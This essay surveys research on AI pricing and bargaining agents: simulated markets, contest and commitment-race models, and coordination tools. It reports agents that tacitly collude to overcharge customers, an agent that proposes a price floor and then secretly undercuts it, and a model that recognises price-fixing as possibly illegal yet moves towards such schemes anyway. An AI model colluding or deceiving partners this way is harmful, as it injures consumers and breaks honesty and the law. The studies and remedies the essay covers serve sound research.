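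In this market, ordinary competition leads to a price of 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. When the prompt mentioned that lower prices sell more, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. When it stressed profitability, prices were higher and sometimes exceeded the monopoly level. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the profitability prompt, and the average price was 1.79.

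The agents' written plans rarely mentioned price wars, but when they did, it was nearly always to warn against starting one. To test whether these warnings had any effect, the researchers reset the runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This led to substantially higher prices. Agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own over several rounds, which makes undercutting less profitable.

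Real competitors will probably use different software and have different information. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these differences affect collusion, mainly using the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two agents told to value long-run profit | 22% |
| One of them told to value only immediate profit | 10% |
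| One of them with less data on past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three agents | 36% |
| Four agents | 11% |
| Five agents | 3% |

However, four sellers are not always enough to protect customers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested the cheapest model from each of four companies in a similar market with four agents. Groups of Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn over competition, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents captured none, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Mixing the models did not reliably lower prices.

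The way a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that chose a price each round after seeing a full list of past prices still kept prices high. Agents that worked from a summary and updated their pricing every 25 rounds drifted towards competition.

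Firms have an incentive to choose the more profitable set-up. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that prompts refined for profit made high prices more stable, and that the effect carried over to new markets. Agents can also avoid competing by specialising in different products, as they did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024).

These results all come from simulated markets with a handful of sellers. The amount of overcharging varies too much between models and set-ups to predict what real shops would do, but overcharging can clearly happen without sellers meeting in secret to fix prices.

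### What breaks a cartel

Agents that can talk to each other have tried to fix prices explicitly, with mixed success. In a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run vending businesses, three models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two by GPT and one by Kimi. Claude also identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, but later moved towards similar schemes anyway.

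These cartels failed because each member gains by cheating, which is also why boycotts fail. The temptation to cheat protects customers from cartels, but the tools that would strengthen a boycott would strengthen a cartel too. Each vending agent could put down a deposit and lose it for selling below $2.15, and cheating would be easy to spot because the prices are public. A smart contract could enforce such a deal even though no court would.

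Telling agents not to collude isn't enough to stop them. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tried three remedies on pairs of sellers. A warning in the prompt lowered prices without eliminating the overcharge. Deducting the damages a firm could expect to pay for overcharging brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding a new seller worked best. *Institutional AI* (2026) similarly found that enforcement during the game suppressed market-sharing better than a ban written into the prompt.

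Buyers' agents can also help by tempting cartel members to undercut each other. Suppose two shops both charge $100 for a dehumidifier that costs them $60, and together they sell 2,000 a year. A shop that cuts its price to $99 wins every customer until its rival responds. If that takes a day, the shop gains only about $100. But if the buyers pool a year's purchases into one order and ask for sealed bids, a winning bid of $99 would earn $78,000, compared with $40,000 from half the market at $100. The shops might still take turns winning if they expected a similar order every year, so organisers should vary the timing and invite outside bidders.

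### When both sides organise

Suppose a block of flats would cost 1,000 nearby residents $100 each in noise and lost light, and would be worth $120 each to 1,000 future tenants. The council will decide, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spent on lobbying, as in the contest model. If everyone acts alone, people free ride on their own side, and the two sides together spend about $55. If agents organise each side to act as a single bidder, the total rises to about $54,500, but the tenants' chance of winning is still 55%.

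Organising can also reduce total spending on a contest if it unites people who would otherwise compete with one another. When ten users compete separately for a prize of 100, they spend 90 in total. If they formed two teams of five, each agreeing to share the prize among its members, they would spend 50. The effect depends on whether people previously competed with their teammates or left the work to them.

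The organised residents and tenants can also settle, which 2,000 strangers couldn't. If they fight, the tenants can expect to end up $35,700 ahead after paying for the fight, and the residents can expect to end up $20,700 ahead of where they would be if the flats were built and they got nothing. Both sides do better than by fighting if the flats are built and the tenants pay the residents between $20,700 and $84,300.

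That bargain depends on both sides having fairly realistic expectations. If each side planned to spend the same amount but believed it had an 80% chance of winning, the residents would want at least $55,200 and the tenants would offer no more than $53,750. Agents that forecast well could bring the two estimates closer. Each side also has to be able to bind its own members, or a second group of residents may demand more after the first has been paid.

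Some people will refuse payment on principle. For values such as a neighbourhood's character, Krier suggests negotiations in which everyone has an equal vote regardless of wealth. But Krier's own developer example puts a price on neighbourhood character, so someone would first have to decide which disputes can be settled with money.

### Threats and the race to commit

A conditional threat is a binding promise to do harm unless the other side complies. The technology that makes conditional commitments believable works equally well for threats. A threat can also be cheaper than a promise of payment, because the party making it spends money only if the other side refuses.

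Suppose the residents' agents bind them to spend $90,000 fighting the flats unless the tenants pay them $110,000. Against that much opposition, the tenants could expect to gain only about $2,000 by fighting, while paying would leave them with $10,000. So they pay, and the residents never spend the $90,000. If the tenants refused, the residents would have to carry out the threat and could expect to lose about $3,400.

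The tenants can make threats too. Suppose the two sides have a gain of 100 to divide. A side that commits binds itself to refuse less than 90, and a side that waits will accept whatever is left.

| | Other side waits | Other side commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 50, 50 | 10, 90 |
| **Commit** | 90, 10 | 0, 0 |

Once one side has visibly committed, the other does best to give in. Each side therefore hurries to commit first, which is called a commitment race. Fast agents make this more dangerous, because an agent that stops to check what the other side wants, or whether the other side has already committed, may lose the race. If neither side can see what the other has done, then in the equilibrium where both behave alike, each commits 80% of the time. They clash 64% of the time and average 18 each, when they could have had 50 each.

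A mediator could remove the advantage of moving first by opening both sides' demands at the same moment and cancelling any that can't be met together. A waiting period before threats become binding would also help. A group might instead promise to ask for no more than half if its rival does the same, but the rival could still commit first to refusing equal terms. A group can also announce that it never gives in to threats, but this deters only rivals that hear it before making an irrevocable threat.

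Users can also let their agents promise payments freely but require a group vote before an agent commits anyone to a damaging fight. This would slow the race without preventing useful deals. Neither side would want to be the only one restricted, so the rule would work best if the platform they share applied it to both.

### Better agents for richer users

A wealthy user may be able to afford an agent that bargains better. One reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute's page for Krier's essay worries that somebody with a more powerful agent could cheat the payment system or bribe whoever enforces the rules. The reader adds that agents might differ in intelligence much more than people do.

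The pricing experiments suggest that a more capable or forceful agent doesn't always do better. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, the larger one led prices up and the smaller one followed. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini led by raising prices the most, but it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which priced a few cents below it. Instructions can matter as much as the model. When Fish and colleagues paired two copies of GPT-4 with different prompts, the one whose prompt mentioned undercutting earned more.

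Setting a price is different from negotiating one, though. A seller that follows a rival's high price benefits from the rival's restraint, but a weak agent in direct bargaining has nobody to follow. The contracts in *CoopEval* are closer to direct bargaining. Gemini without reasoning earned about twice as much as Claude, which suggests that a user could lose out because their agent is generous as well as because it lacks ability.

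Krier expects the gap between rich and poor to narrow, pointing out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But a rich user can run many agents for longer on the same problem, which probably matters little in a dispute over noise and a great deal in a lawsuit. For the early years, Krier proposes publicly funded basic agents, similar to public defenders, and vouchers for important purposes such as healthcare choices and taking part in democracy. An alternative is to give everyone an equal allowance of computing power to use as they like.

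The best argument that agents will reduce inequality is that scattered groups now have the highest organising costs. Suppose pollution from a factory does $20 of harm to each of 10,000 residents, and organising them costs $25 per person. They would have to spend $250,000 to prevent $200,000 of harm. The factory pays a lobbyist $10,000. If agents cut both costs by 98%, the factory saves $9,800, while the residents can organise for $5,000, far less than the $200,000 they have at stake.

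This argument covers only the cost of organising. Each resident would still rather let the others pay, and the factory has no such problem. The factory may also get good agents first and secure a permit before the residents organise. Another reader of Krier's essay points out that companies may not find it worthwhile to negotiate with so many customers, even if refusing loses them some business. That reader recommends large intermediary institutions, much like the organisers of joint purchases.

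### Choosing tools that are hard to abuse

In *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, the research organisation Forethought thinks AI could soon help groups reach decisions, negotiate, find partners, settle disputes and check that others keep their word. It warns that the same tools could help AI companies collude against everyone else, or help a small group plot a coup. It therefore recommends concentrating on designs that are more useful to potential victims than to attackers, rather than speeding up all such tools equally.

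The case for building these tools has three parts. The benefits could be very large, and the tools may help people organise against these same abuses. Companies will probably build coordination tools anyway, so careful early work can influence which versions spread. Some tools seem hard to misuse, such as open systems that help a large group find common ground, or software that anyone can use to look for loopholes in an organisation's rules. Forethought is unsure whether the other tools would do more good than harm, and calls for more research.

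Privacy is the hardest part of the design. Software that matches people with similar aims has to collect information about what they want. Showing that information too widely lets governments and companies use it for surveillance, but hiding it from everyone lets criminals use the service to find accomplices. A reasonable compromise for collective pledges would be to hide members' names but publish the group's purpose and terms. A tenants' union loses little if its landlord can read its demands, while a price-fixing ring would risk prosecution by publishing its terms.

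Openness does not stop groups that can coordinate without these tools. The GPT-4 sellers kept prices high just by tracking each other's prices, and more visible prices could make this easier. Openness also does not stop a group powerful enough to ignore public objections.

### Promises from the powerful

Bargains with a government are especially vulnerable to either side breaking its promise. Suppose a ruler earns $100 million a year from a monopoly that costs the public $300 million. The public could offer $150 million a year to end it, and both sides would be better off. But the ruler could take the money and bring the monopoly back. If the ruler gave up power first, the public could stop paying.

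Krier calls this the "political Coase theorem" problem and attributes it to the economist Daron Acemoglu. People with political power can't credibly promise not to use it later, because no higher authority can enforce the promise. Krier accepts that this is difficult and proposes greater transparency. Open negotiations between agents would put a visible price on what a ruler took, and automated audits could look for bribery and misused public money.

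Audits make a broken promise more likely to be detected, but a ruler who faces no penalty can still break it openly.

Citizens can themselves punish a ruler who breaks a promise if enough of them strike, protest or vote against the ruler. Many stay at home because they fear being among the few who turn out, and an assurance contract could remove that fear. Agents could collect pledges in advance that take effect only if an independent auditor reports a breach and enough other people have signed. But a government may be able to order the companies that provide the agents to hand over the list of signatories or switch the agents off.
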